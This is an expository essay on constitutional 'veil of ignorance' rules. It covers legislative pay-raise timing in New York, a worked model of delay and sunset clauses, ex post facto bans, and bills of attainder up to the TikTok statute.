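# Legal devices that hide from rule-makers whom a rule will affect

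## What it means to choose a rule without knowing one's stake

Some legal rules make lawmakers decide before they can tell whether they, their allies or their rivals will gain or lose. A constitution may forbid laws that punish past acts or single out named people, or it may delay a law until after an election. The reasoning is that people who cannot tell which option favours their own side have little to go on except which option is better overall. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls such provisions veil rules, after the "veil of ignorance" in the philosophy of John Rawls. Some recent laws and company policies on artificial intelligence look similar, since they set duties for models that nobody has built yet.

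Legislators' pay is the plainest case. In a special session in December 2022, New York State's legislators voted to raise their base salary from $110,000 to $142,000 (Khan, 2022, *Christmas treat for New York legislators who award themselves 29% salary rise*). The state constitution generally delays such a raise until the next term, after an election, according to *Testimony to the 2026 New York City Quadrennial Advisory Commission* (2026) by Citizens Union, a good-government group in the city. But the election had taken place in November and the next term was days away, so everyone who voted knew whether they would collect the extra $32,000 a year.

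Suppose the same vote had come in the spring. A member with an even chance of re-election would expect to gain an average of $16,000 a year from it, and if she lost, the raise would go to whoever beat her. She might still vote yes because she thinks the job is underpaid, but that judgment would now matter more to her decision relative to her own gain. The change of date would make very little difference to a colleague with a 95% chance of re-election, who would still expect $30,400 a year.

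New York City's charter closes the gap that the state legislators used but leaves another open. According to Citizens Union (2025), the City Council can set its own pay freely except between general election day and 31 December in a year when members are elected. From 1 January, newly seated members can vote themselves a raise that starts at once, knowing exactly who will get it. Members are unsure who will benefit only if a raise must wait until the next term and they cannot vote on it once the election results are in. Citizens Union (2026) said at a hearing that a bill before the Council in July 2026 would add the missing wait, but only for future raises. Members passed the bill on 16 July and also gave themselves an 18.2% raise.

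### Hiding the chooser, or hiding the winner

Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, defines a veil rule as one that suppresses self-interested behaviour by making decision-makers uncertain how the benefits and burdens of a decision will fall. He counts a preference for one's relatives, descendants and political allies as self-interest too. A legislator behind the veil may be as selfish as ever, but she no longer knows which rule would favour her. She might want two things from a rule: a partial stake, which is what she expects to gain if it favours her own side, and a shared gain, which is what every side gets if it is even-handed. A veil rule shrinks the partial stake, and if it shrinks it far enough, the shared gain decides her vote.

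There are two ways to make a decision-maker uncertain of her stake. Suppose she is either A or B, and her decision will affect them both. The first way is to tell her what the decision will do to each of them but conceal which one she is. The second is to let her know that she is A but keep her from knowing whether A or B will fare better. Rawls's thought experiment uses the first method. Actual law mostly has to use the second, because legislators know who they are.

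Rawls wanted to find principles of justice for the basic institutions of a society by asking what free and equal people would agree to if they knew nothing of their own talents, class, values or place in history. They would keep their general knowledge of economics, psychology and the other sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains the purpose of this ignorance by comparing Rawls with John Locke, whose contractors know everything about themselves. Locke supposed that most of them, including all the women and the men without enough property, could rationally give up their political rights to a small class of propertied men in return for the benefits of political society. If nobody knows who owns what, nobody can exploit that bargaining position. The agreement is hypothetical and serves as a way of working out what fairness requires.

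The economist John Harsanyi used the same sort of ignorance as Rawls but reached a different answer, so ignorance can remove bias without settling what an unbiased person ought to choose. *Rational choice and the original position* (Gaus and Thrasher, 2015) traces the difference to how each man modelled the rational chooser. Harsanyi's chooser assigns an equal probability to being anyone and maximises the expected result, and so picks the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls's chooser follows the maximin rule, which picks the society whose worst-off members do best. Suppose a society has two equally large groups and must choose between a constitution that gives them welfare levels of 10 and 2 and one that gives them 6 and 4. Harsanyi's chooser picks the first because its average is 6 rather than 5. Rawls's chooser picks the second because its worse-off group gets 4 rather than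 2.

Vermeule thinks this is not a serious problem for lawyers, because they need much less from veil rules than full justice. Real veil rules are meant to prevent the crudest abuses, such as punishing political enemies retroactively or officials inflating their own salaries, and every serious account of impartiality condemns those.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, also economists, came closer to real politics. Their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent* includes a chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (available on Econlib), about a person choosing how many members of a group must agree before the group can act. If few must agree, others will often impose costs on her, but if nearly everyone must agree, bargaining uses up the benefits. She picks the number that minimizes the two costs combined. Because she cannot foresee which coalition she will be in on any later issue,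 she assumes she will sometimes win and sometimes lose, and looks for a rule that suits the average member. Buchanan and Tullock compare this to players settling the rules of a game before they know how any particular round will go.

Buchanan and Tullock assume only that a player has the ordinary uncertainty people have about the future, not that she has forgotten her own name. This makes their argument more usable than Rawls's but also easier to defeat. To rig the rules, a player would have to predict which issues will come up and how they will turn out under the fair rule. She would then have to find a rule that does better for her on those issues without hurting her more on others, and get the other players to accept it. Buchanan and Tullock think this is usually too hard to do at a founding. They concede that their argument has little relevance to a society split along class, racial or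 religious lines into predictable coalitions, if one coalition already has the advantage and its members can predict quite well how issues will be decided.

In this literature, rule-makers are uncertain about their own stake when they write the constitution. Once it is in force, factions fight for advantage, and other devices must restrain them, such as supermajority votes and outright prohibitions. Vermeule instead asks whether a constitution can repeatedly put ordinary legislators in something like the founders' position by controlling when they decide and in what terms. He finds that several clauses of the United States Constitution can be read as doing this, including the bans on retroactive punishment and the delay on congressional pay rises.

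### Two other ways to deal with a selfish official

Most of the rules that people think of when they worry about self-dealing are conflict-of-interest rules, which make the decision-maker sure that she will not benefit, whereas a veil rule leaves her unsure whether she will. Some conflict-of-interest rules replace the person who has a stake. A judge with a financial interest in a case must step aside (recusal), and the Chief Justice presides when the Senate tries a president, because the vice president would become president if the Senate convicted. Other rules let the person decide but bar her from receiving the benefit (ineligibility).

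In 1791 the French Constituent Assembly was writing a constitution that would create a new legislature. Its members could expect to win seats there, which gave them a reason to make the new body too powerful. At Robespierre's suggestion, they voted to make themselves ineligible for the first legislature elected under the constitution. This "self-denying ordinance" kept the drafters from writing rules for their own benefit, as a veil rule would, but it did so by making each drafter certain that he would not sit. Vermeule points out that a veil version would have filled the new seats by lot, so that any drafter might have ended up inside the legislature or outside it. A lottery would also have addressed two problems that the ordinance left. A drafter who was certain to be outside might have had a reason to make the legislature too weak, and he kept a stake in it if his friends could still stand.

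The blind trust is a harder case because it belongs to conflict-of-interest law, yet Vermeule treats it as a veil rule. An official who regulates the stock market hands her investments to a trustee, who manages them without telling her what she owns. Her decisions will still make her richer or poorer, but she cannot tell which will do which. That meets Vermeule's definition of a veil, and he is right to add that little depends on the label. At first, though, she knows exactly what she handed over, and her ignorance grows only as the trustee buys and sells. If she knows that the trust holds shares, she also knows that a decision which lifts the whole market will benefit her. The trust therefore hides her stake in one company against another far better than it hides her stake in the market as a whole. A rule that made her sell everything and hold cash would deal with both problems, but it would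 cost her more.

Vermeule regards the separation of powers as the Constitution's normal defence against self-dealing, and veil rules as an occasional supplement. James Madison thought it hopeless to give citizens the same interests, so he preferred to leave selfish motives alone and remove the opportunities to act on them, by dividing decisions among institutions with competing ambitions. This works when the institutions' interests are opposed, but the New York pay votes show that they may not be. Governor Kathy Hochul could have vetoed the 2022 raise, but she had already said that she supported the idea, and she signed the bill shortly before New Year's Day, according to WSKG's *Regional lawmakers explain their votes on New York Legislature pay raise* (2023). A bill can also be written so that their interests align. The city bill of July 2026 raised the mayor's salary along with everybody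 else's, as Citizens Union (2026) noted, so the official whose signature it awaited stood to gain from it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he would not take the money, according to ABC7 New York's *Mayor Mamdani said he won't accept raise after New York City Council* (2026), but that was a personal decision and not a result of the division of powers.

### The devices, and what to ask of each

Vermeule examines prospectivity, generality, durability and delay, and adds a note on random selection. Lawmakers also use some close relatives of these. In a sentence each:

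- Prospectivity requires a law to govern only conduct that comes after it, so that legislators cannot check who has already done the thing they are about to punish.
- Generality requires a law to apply to an open class and not to chosen persons, so that the legislators' friends may one day fall under it as well.
- Durability is how long a decision can be expected to stay in force, and a long life makes choosers reckon with years in which they cannot foresee their own interests.
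- A sunrise clause provides that a law takes effect only after a substantial delay or a stated event, which cuts out the near future that legislators can see best.
- An intervening election requirement lets a measure take effect, or pass a second time, only after voters have chosen a new legislature.
- A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- A conditional trigger makes a provision apply only if a stated event or measurement occurs, as when Congress settles who will succeed a dead president while the president is still alive.
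- Random selection leaves part of the outcome to a lottery, and constitutional law hardly ever uses it.

Enacting one of these devices does not guarantee that it works. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *The Veil of Ignorance* (2003) advises law students who set up a thought experiment of this kind to specify who goes behind the veil, what they know, when they choose and how they deliberate. A philosopher can stipulate the answers, but anyone assessing a real rule has to find out whose stake it hides, how well, for how long, and whether the rule still binds when the uncertainty ends.

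People may be uncertain of their own stakes when their group is not. An election conceals which members will draw the higher salary, but a party with a secure majority still knows that most of the money will go to its own people. A stake can also be poorly hidden, as it is for the member with the 95% chance of re-election. With Buchanan and Tullock's permanent coalitions, everyone in the chamber can know whom a rule will hurt even if its wording is completely general.

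An otherwise sound veil fails if the uncertainty ends before the decision is final. In Albany it ended in November, some weeks before the vote. A device may also cover the wrong period. If legislators care mainly about the next two years and can foresee them clearly, their ignorance about the next twenty will matter little to them.

The last question, which thought experiments skip, is whether rule-makers stay bound once they learn their stakes. *John Rawls and the Veil of Ignorance* (Davies) explains that Rawls's choosers have to live with what they chose after the veil lifts, but Rawls simply stipulates that they are bound. Real legislators who learn who won can repeal the rule, read it narrowly or find a way round it. In late 2025 the New York City Council had to postpone a pay vote because it fell within weeks when the charter forbids such votes. The Council then held the public hearing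 during those weeks and planned to vote in January on a bill that backdated the raise, which Citizens Union (2025) called "an end-run around the legal ban". The next-term rule in the 2026 bill could be undone more simply, because the Council made it by ordinary legislation and a later Council that wants its money sooner can try to amend it the same way.

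## How delay, permanence and expiry change the pull of self-interest: a worked model

Economists who study constitutions often claim that people choose a rule more impartially the longer it will last, because they cannot foresee their own interests decades ahead. Vermeule cites *The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan 2018, first published in 1985) for this claim and finds the same argument in the records of the 1787 convention that drafted the United States Constitution. George Mason told the delegates that within a few years the descendants of the rich would be living among the lowest classes, so even a selfish man should want rules that looked after the poor. Gouverneur Morris saw little selfish reason to fight for one's home state, since nobody could say where he or his children would live the next year.

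Vermeule is unconvinced, noting that delegates from large and small states often pursued their short-term interests anyway and had to settle the major questions partly by open bargaining. He attributes this to discounting, the habit of giving later benefits less weight than early ones. A permanent rule also has effects next year, which choosers can see clearly and care about most. A rational chooser will accept the rule if those effects benefit her enough, even when she can predict that it will hurt her later.

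Each side is right under some conditions, and a small model shows which. Its numbers are illustrations and not estimates for any real legislature.

### Two parties and two rules

Suppose two parties compete for control of a legislature, and each year they swap places with probability s. The party in power today must decide how the state will allocate free broadcasting time. Under a tilted rule, whichever party is in power gets most of the airtime, gaining d a year while the other party loses d. Under an even-handed rule, the parties split the airtime, which is worth g a year to each, perhaps because they stop spending money on fights over the schedule. The two parties together always do better under the even-handed rule, because the tilted rule only moves d from one to the other, but the ruling party considers only its own payoff when it chooses.

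Today's ruling party would certainly gain d from the tilted rule this year. Its expected gain in later years depends on how much more likely it is to be in power than out. The difference between those two probabilities is its lead, which is 1 today. Each year the parties either keep their places, with probability 1 − s, which preserves the lead, or swap, with probability s, which reverses it. On average, then, each year multiplies the lead by (1 − s) − s, or 1 − 2s. With s = 0.1, the lead is 0.8 after one year (a 90% chance of being in power against 10%), 0.64 after two years and only 0.11 after ten (about 55% against 45%). The party can therefore expect the tilted rule to bring it (1 − 2s)^t × d in the year that is t years from now.

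The party also cares less about later years. Let δ be the weight it gives to a benefit one year away, compared with the same benefit now, so that year t has a weight of δ^t. A party with δ = 0.7 values a dollar next year at 70 cents today. Since 1 + x + x² + … adds up to 1/(1 − x) for any x between 0 and 1, a permanent rule offers the ruling party:

partial stake = d / (1 − δ(1 − 2s))

shared gain = g / (1 − δ)

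ratio of partial stake to shared gain = (d/g) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − 2s))

If the ratio is above 1, a selfish ruling party picks the tilted rule, and if it is below 1, the even-handed one.

A delay of T years removes the first T years from both sums. Discounting shrinks both by δ^T, which cancels out of the ratio, but the party's lead has also shrunk by the time the rule starts, which reduces only the partial stake. So a delay multiplies the ratio by (1 − 2s)^T. If the rule instead starts at once and expires after L years, the ratio for a permanent rule is multiplied by (1 − (δ(1 − 2s))^L) / (1 − δ^L). This factor is greater than 1 when s is between 0 and one half, so expiry makes the tilted rule relatively more attractive.

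With s = 0.1 and a tilted rule worth three times as much per year as the even-handed one (d = 3g), the ratios are:

| The rule | Patient party (δ = 0.95) | Impatient party (δ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts now and is permanent | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Starts in ten years and is permanent | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Starts now and expires after two years | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Starts in ten years and expires two years later | 0.3 | 0.3 |

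### Impatience defeats permanence, and delay repairs it

Permanence is enough to make the patient party choose the even-handed rule. At first the tilted rule is worth three times as much to it, but that rule's expected value falls by a fifth each year, while the even-handed rule's value stays at g. From year five onwards, the even-handed rule is worth more. The patient party puts 77% of its total weight on those later years, which is enough to outweigh the tilted rule's early advantage. The impatient party is just as uncertain about who will be in power in twenty years, but it puts only 17% of its weight on year five onwards, so it picks the tilted rule.

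This illustrates Vermeule's objection numerically. He adds that uncertainty about the distant future strengthens the effect of discounting. A party that knows it will lose power for good in year five has a strong reason to avoid the tilted rule, because it must count a loss of d in every year after that. A party that is merely unsure counts those years at close to zero. At most, distant uncertainty makes the tilted rule worthless in those years, which gives the even-handed rule an advantage of g in each.

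Vermeule also argues that if the near-term effects of a rule are clear and the long-term effects are guesswork, it makes sense to ignore the long term. A party that ignores everything beyond two years acts as if every rule expired after two years, so its ratio is 2.7 even if δ is 0.95, and making the rule permanent does not change it. This argument is weaker than the first, because being unsure who will be in power is different from being unsure whether the even-handed rule will do any good. If the party is confident of getting g in year twenty whoever governs, it has no reason to leave that year out.

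Brennan and Buchanan argue that people rationally discount the future more in collective decisions than in their private affairs, because a voter cannot count on later majorities to follow through on a long-term plan. In their example, one option leads to a payoff of 1,000 if a later vote goes her way, and another pays 600. She would choose the first if both decisions were hers alone, but if she gives the later vote only even odds, she takes the 600. Brennan and Buchanan present this as a reason to have constitutional rules. But their argument also weakens the case for permanence as a veil, since writing a constitution is itself a collective decision. They could reply that a rule that binds later majorities removes the voter's doubts about them, so she no longer has reason to discount so heavily. That may be true, but only if she can expect the rule to hold.

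As Vermeule explains, a delay only removes the years that legislators can foresee and creates no new uncertainty. A ten-year delay brings the impatient party's ratio down from 2.0 to 0.2, because by the time either rule starts, the party is almost as likely to be out of power as in it. A delay doesn't make anyone more patient, so the party still cares mostly about the first few years of the rule, but those years no longer favour it. More broadly, Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, since it affects which groups and officials gain or lose. They argue that lawmakers should use timing rules to reduce conflicts of interest between legislators and the public.

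A ten-year delay cuts the present value of the even-handed rule to 60% for the patient party and to 3% for the impatient one. For the impatient party, the rule would be worth 3.3g if it started now, but only 0.09g if it started in ten years. Passing any bill takes time and political favours, and if the party values those at more than 0.09g, it will do nothing. So the parties that most need a delay to stop them favouring themselves are also the most likely to lose interest in legislating because of it.

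A ten-year delay also harms the public, which goes without a useful rule for a decade and may then get one that is out of date. Vermeule thinks that a ten-year delay on all legislation might hide legislators' interests very well and still be disastrous, because the laws in force at any time would be the work of ill-informed legislators from a decade earlier. A four-year delay is enough in the example, since it lowers the impatient party's ratio to 0.8 and preserves 24% of the value of acting. The best delay is probably the shortest one that brings the ratio safely below 1, and its length depends on how often power changes hands.

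Expiry has the opposite effect from delay because it keeps the years that the ruling party can foresee and discards the rest. With a two-year sunset clause, even the patient party has a ratio of 2.7. It is certain to be in power in the first year and 90% likely to be in the second, so taking the airtime is in its interest. A ten-year sunset gives 1.5, and the rule would have to last 19 years before the patient party preferred to be even-handed. The decision at expiry is no fairer, because whoever is in power faces the same choice with the same ratio and picks the tilted rule again. Legislatures have other reasons to use sunsets, but in this model a sunset hides a stake only when combined with a delay, as in the last row of the table.

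### When power rarely changes hands

These results depend on s. If s is 0.01, a party that takes power keeps it for a century on average. The patient party's ratio for a permanent rule then rises from 0.6 to 2.2, and the impatient party's from 2.0 to 2.9. A ten-year delay lowers these ratios only to 1.8 and 2.3, because today's ruling party still has a 91% chance of being in power when the rule starts. The patient party would choose the even-handed rule only if the delay were at least 39 years, and the impatient party only if it were at least 53.

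At s = 0 the ratio is d/g, or 3, whatever the start date, the duration or the party's patience. The same is true if the tilted rule gives the airtime to a named party rather than to whichever party is in power, because the named party keeps its advantage even in opposition. This is why Vermeule says that durability cannot produce a veil without generality, and the same limit applies to delay.

The persistence of people's positions therefore matters most. Buchanan and Tullock's exception for permanent coalitions rests on the same point. In the chapter on Econlib, they add that even a society of very different groups and classes can choose its rules impartially if people can move between them. In the model, s measures that mobility, which can differ from one stake to another. Control of a legislature may change hands every few years while a region, a religion or an industry stays in the minority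 for generations, and a delay that hides the first kind of stake will not hide the second.

The value of s also varies between countries. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) examines all presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945 to see how winning affects the chance of keeping power beyond the term won. It finds that winning helps on average, but that the advantage is short-lived and differs markedly between contexts. The delay needed could therefore be much longer in some countries than in others.

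*Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009) found that frequent changes of power encourage compromise. This contrasts with the better-known argument of the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire that a secure ruler governs better than an insecure one because he expects to be around to enjoy the results. In the 2009 model, the group in power divides up everything the society produces and cannot bind its successors. Efficient cooperation survives only if each ruling group prefers its agreed share to seizing everything once, after which the groups out of power stop producing. The agreed share is the same whoever rules, but a group expects more after a seizure if it is likely to stay in power, so persistence makes seizing more attractive.

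The restraint there comes from fear of the consequences, not from a veil, but with two groups, the advantage of being in power after cooperation breaks down is one period's payoff divided by 1 − δ(1 − 2s), the same expression that gives the value of the tilted rule above. The 2011 version by Acemoglu and colleagues also shows why societies may not drift towards more turnover. In a numerical example, both groups prefer frequent changes of power if they choose before knowing who will rule first. Once one of them is in power, more turnover need not make both better off, so people would also need a veil to choose s impartially.

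More turnover is not always better. *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise* studies parties that alternate in office and are tempted to overspend. Stronger competition helps them restrain each other, but it can destroy their compromise if the government can issue debt. The airtime example has no equivalent of debt, because the ruling party cannot use up next year's airtime today. Where a party can take future benefits early, the prospect of losing power gives it a reason to do so.

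### Several parties, risk and repeal

The model also leaves out things that could change its results, such as additional parties. Suppose there are four parties instead of two, the ruling party still loses power with probability 0.1 each year, each rival is equally likely to replace it, and the three parties out of power share the cost d. The ruling party's stake then fades more slowly, because the party starts much further above its long-run share of power, which is now a quarter. After ten years, 24% of the stake is left, compared with 11% with two parties.

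The parties are also indifferent to risk, so they don't mind a gamble between winning and losing the same amount. Most people dislike such gambles. If a loss weighs 1.5 times as much as an equal gain, the patient party's ratio for a permanent rule falls from 0.6 to 0.03, but the impatient party's falls only from 2.0 to 1.8. Risk aversion thus helps most where permanence was already working. It has less effect on the impatient party, which expects its losses to come late and discounts them along with everything else.

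The model also leaves out retaliation. Real parties face each other repeatedly and may hold back because they expect their rivals to do the same, and formal rules can interfere with this restraint. *The Dynamics of Political Compromise* models two parties whose strength changes by chance and finds that supermajority requirements, which are supposed to constrain the party in power, can reduce compromise.

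Leaving out repeal is a more serious omission. No ruling party would want to repeal the tilted rule, because it always favours whoever is in power. The even-handed rule is much less safe, because an impatient party that takes over later will want to replace it, perhaps before it starts, if it is delayed. Suppose the party choosing today expects the tilted rule to last but sees a 10% chance each year that somebody will scrap the even-handed rule and leave both parties with nothing from then on. For the patient party, that alone raises the ratio from 0.6 to 1.8, so it now picks the tilted rule.

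## Laws that may not look back or name their targets

In the airtime model, a delay achieves nothing if the law names the party that will get the airtime, or if it punishes something that only one party has done. In the second case, lawmakers know whom the law will hurt, however late it takes effect. Constitutions therefore restrict what a law may refer to as well as when it starts, by requiring laws to be prospective (applying only to future acts) and general (not naming their targets).

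### Punishing what people have already done

Vermeule gives two reasons for prospectivity: predicting is harder than looking back, and people who know about a law in advance can avoid it. Suppose a legislature wants to penalise lending money to a certain political movement. If the law covers past loans, legislators can find out who the lenders were and check that none are friends before voting. If it covers only future loans, they have to guess who will lend, and an enemy who hears about the law can stop lending.

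The English Parliament used to pass retroactive laws against individuals. Justice Samuel Chase listed some of the victims in the US Supreme Court case *Calder v. Bull* (1798). In 1641, Parliament declared the Earl of Strafford's acts treason, although they had not been treason when he committed them. In 1696, it condemned Sir John Fenwick on weaker evidence than the ordinary law required. Chase thought nearly everyone who supported such measures acted from ambition or from "personal resentment and vindictive malice", and believed the US Constitution banned these measures for that reason.

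The Constitution has two Ex Post Facto Clauses, one for Congress and one for the states. Justice Chase read them as forbidding four kinds of law: those that make a crime of an act that was innocent at the time, make a past crime more serious, increase its punishment, or loosen the rules of evidence in order to convict. The third kind still comes up. Florida gave prisoners credits towards early release because its prisons were overcrowded, and later cancelled some of the credits. Krent explains in *Should Bouie Be Buoyed?* that the resulting case, *Lynce v. Mathis*, reaffirmed that a legislature may not extend the punishment for crimes already committed.

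An older view holds that the clauses protect law-abiding people from unfair surprise. Vermeule calls this circular, since people are surprised by a retroactive law partly because they expect the Constitution to forbid it. He also finds it unattractive when the defendant is, for example, a man who tortured and killed his own children, since he can hardly complain that the public's reaction surprised him. The veil account rests on what legislators could do to anyone they disliked if the rule made exceptions for people who deserved punishment, so it doesn't depend on sympathy for the defendant.

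### Why civil laws escape

*Calder* is an awkward founding case for a veil rule. A Connecticut probate court had rejected Normand Morrison's will, giving the Calders a claim to his property. The Bulls, who stood to inherit under the will, missed the deadline to appeal. The state legislature then set the decision aside and ordered a new hearing, which the Bulls won. Every legislator who voted for this could have known which family would gain and which would lose. The Supreme Court upheld the legislature's act because the ex post facto clauses cover only criminal punishment.

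Chase drew the line there partly because lawyers and earlier state constitutions had used "ex post facto" in the narrow sense. He also reasoned that if the ban covered all backward-looking laws, the clauses that protect contracts and forbid states to make paper money legal tender would be unnecessary. And he thought some backward-looking laws were good, including pardons. Another justice, James Iredell, warned that without the power to pass retroactive civil laws, government would often be unable to function.

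If the trouble is that legislators can see who will lose, a retroactive tax or a reopened lawsuit is as bad as a retroactive criminal law, so this reasoning does not explain why a veil rule should stop at criminal law. Krent (1996), in *The Puzzling Boundary Between Criminal and Civil Retroactive Lawmaking*, offers an explanation based on political influence, which Vermeule summarises. Convicted felons cannot vote, rarely have money and have no trade association, and their stigma deters potential allies. The people hurt by retroactive civil laws usually have both money and allies, so they can protect their own interests.

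Vermeule has two objections. The first is that interest groups may fight hardest when they know that a bill will hurt them, so a retroactive bill could provoke enough opposition to make a constitutional ban unnecessary. This is not very persuasive against Krent, who argues that felons cannot put up such a fight. The second, better objection is that Krent's argument fits laws that lengthen the sentences of people already convicted, but the main purpose of the ban is to stop legislatures from inventing new crimes and applying them to the past. The people targeted by such a law have no convictions yet, so they can still vote and lobby.

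Vermeule argues that the puzzle is mostly an illusion. The clauses may originally have covered civil laws too, and other parts of the Constitution sometimes fill the gap. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law as it applied to a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965 and now had to pay for retired miners' health care. Where a gap remains, he suggests that criminal penalties do more damage than civil ones, so preventing their abuse is worth the loss of information and flexibility, while for ordinary regulation it is not. That is sensible, but it makes a law's treatment depend on how much it can hurt people rather than on how clearly legislators can see whom it will hurt.

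In a January 2026 opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, Justice Clarence Thomas complains that the Court's modern tests depend largely on whether the legislature labels a law criminal or civil. A legislature that wants to punish its enemies retroactively therefore has some control over whether the ban applies. Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argues that in 1798 "punishment" for a "crime" meant any coercive penalty for a public wrong. On that reading, the clauses would cover many laws that legislatures now call civil, though not a private dispute like the Calders'.

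### Writing the rules before anyone needs them

Prospectivity has probably worked best in laws about who becomes president. Under the Constitution, Congress is to provide for cases such as the death of both the president and the vice president. Vermeule points out that Congress could write a clear succession law after such a disaster. But its members would then know the candidates and would manoeuvre to install their own.

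After the presidential election of 1876, several states' electoral votes were in dispute, and there was no settled procedure for choosing between rival returns. Congress did not create a commission to decide the matter until January 1877, when everyone already knew which rulings would elect which candidate. The fifteen members voted eight to seven to award every disputed electoral vote to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes.

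Nine years later the Senate debated a permanent procedure, which became the Electoral Count Act of 1887 and lasted for more than a century. Senator John Sherman told his colleagues that this was a good time to decide because a new administration had just begun, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision". Sherman wanted to be president and sought the Republican nomination in 1888, but in 1886 he could not know which states would send disputed returns or which candidate those returns would favour.

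The Electoral Count Act still left room for self-interested readings once the stakes became clear. In January 2021 allies of Donald Trump, the defeated president, argued that Vice President Mike Pence could refuse to count certain electoral votes. Pence disagreed, and Congress rewrote the Act in December 2022 to rule the argument out.

Passing a law before a crisis also fails to hide whom it will affect if lawmakers already know who would benefit first. In 1945 President Truman, a Democrat without a vice president, asked Congress to put the Speaker of the House, then also a Democrat, next in line for the presidency. By the time Congress passed the law in 1947, the Republicans had won the House, so everyone voting knew that the law would immediately put a Republican next in line.

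### What generality adds

Several constitutional rules push legislators towards generality. The US Constitution bans bills of attainder, laws that punish identified people without a trial. It also requires import duties and bankruptcy laws to be uniform across the country, and its guarantee of equal protection lets courts question laws that single people out. Most state constitutions restrict "special" laws, which apply to a particular person, company or place. Montana's clause, reproduced in 50 Constitutions' *Local and special legislation*, forbids special laws "when a general act is, or can be made, applicable".

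Article 19 of Germany's Basic Law requires any law that restricts a basic right to apply generally and not merely to a single case. The Constitutional Court treats this as a ban on picking one case out of a group of similar ones. In 2016 the court accepted a statute that named each German nuclear plant and set its closing date, because the statute covered all of them.

Vermeule argues that generality restrains legislators because a general law might one day catch them or their allies. Justice Robert Jackson gave a different reason in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). New York City had banned advertising on vehicles but let businesses advertise themselves on their own trucks. Railway Express, which sold advertising space on its trucks, objected to the distinction. Jackson agreed with his colleagues that the rule was valid, but argued that no protection against arbitrary government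 is more effective than making officials impose on everyone what they would impose on a minority. If officials can pick out a few people, he wrote, they "escape the political retribution" that a wider rule would bring.

Jackson's argument holds even when legislators know exactly whom a law will affect. Suppose a legislator gains 10 from a law that hurts a rival firm and loses 3 for every friendly firm it hurts. A law that names the rival is worth 10 to her. A general law that also hurts two friendly firms is worth only 4, and one that hurts four is worth −2, so she votes against it. Generality is a useful restraint here, but it isn't a veil, because she knew everybody's position from the start. A veil requires the class to be open, so that she can't tell who will be in it later.

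### Three ways to hang a thief

Vermeule uses three imaginary statutes to distinguish prospectivity from generality. The first imposes the death penalty on anyone who steals from now on. The second imposes death on everyone who stole in the past, when theft was legal or carried a lighter penalty. The third imposes death on anyone named Vermeule who steals from now on. Here he assumes that only one person has that name and that no other law prohibits theft.

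The first law is both prospective and general, and it is valid under current doctrine. A legislator voting for it has to consider that her son may steal something next year. The second is general because it covers every past thief. She may not know who most of them are, but she needs to know only whether she or her friends have stolen anything. If they haven't, the law can never apply to them. The third is prospective, so Vermeule can avoid it by not stealing, but nobody else has to worry about it.

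So each requirement fails without the other. The second statute also shows how closely they are related. Looking back is one way to close a class, since nobody can join or leave the group of people who had stolen before a certain date.

The bans bind legislatures only. A prosecutor can still wait to see who breaks a general law and then choose whom to charge.

### When is a class closed?

One test for a forbidden attainder is whether the law defines a closed class, meaning one whose membership cannot change after the law passes. The test comes close to checking whether legislators were behind a veil, but the Supreme Court has not accepted it as sufficient. According to Vermeule, the worry is that it would forbid harmless burdens, such as barring people with epilepsy from operating dangerous machinery without a licence.

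The class in that example isn't really closed, because people develop epilepsy every year, and a legislator's child may be among them. A law that applied only to people who had epilepsy on the day it passed would have a closed class, but it would be hard to defend as a safety measure. The test may therefore forbid fewer sensible laws than the Court feared.

A more serious fault of requiring only that the affected class be open is that this would permit some bad laws. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime for anyone who was a member of the Communist Party, or had been in the previous five years, to serve as an officer of a labour union. The class was open, since people could still join the party, or leave it and wait five years, but no legislator who voted for the law can have feared falling into that class.

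When courts decide whether a law is a bill of attainder, they now look mainly at whether it punishes. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Retroactive Legislation* describes a two-part test under which a bill of attainder must apply to an identified person or group and must punish them without a trial. Its example is *Cummings v. Missouri* (1867), in which the Supreme Court struck down rules that kept former Confederate sympathisers out of certain jobs. Although those rules named nobody, they were based on past loyalties and their purpose was easy to see.

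A law can name its target if it has a believable purpose other than punishment. In 1974 Congress took control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers through a law that applied only to him. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977 because his papers were the ones at risk, which made him a "legitimate class of one". Vermeule calls the decision dubious. The Congressional Research Service (2019) contrasts two later cases from the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2018 the court upheld a ban on federal agencies' use of products from Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company, because Congress wanted to protect government computers. In 2003 it struck down a law that changed the visitation rights of one father accused of abusing his child. The law burdened him heavily, and the court found the non-punitive explanations for it implausible.

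The clearest recent example of a law that names its target is the 2024 statute against TikTok. It bars app stores and hosting companies from supporting any "foreign adversary controlled application". The statute names ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, and covers any app that belongs to it. Other apps are covered only if they have more than a million monthly users, their owners are under a foreign adversary's control, and the president finds that they pose a significant threat to national security, after giving public notice and reporting to Congress.

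The statute names one target and also covers an open class. Legislators thinking about the general procedure had to consider which companies a future president might use it against, but they knew the law would apply to TikTok. TikTok also did not get the notice and the finding that the general procedure requires. It argued in court that this was a bill of attainder. In December 2024 the same appeals court rejected the claim, holding that a requirement to sell the business or leave the market was not punishment and that Congress was pursuing national security. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025, but it considered only freedom of speech.

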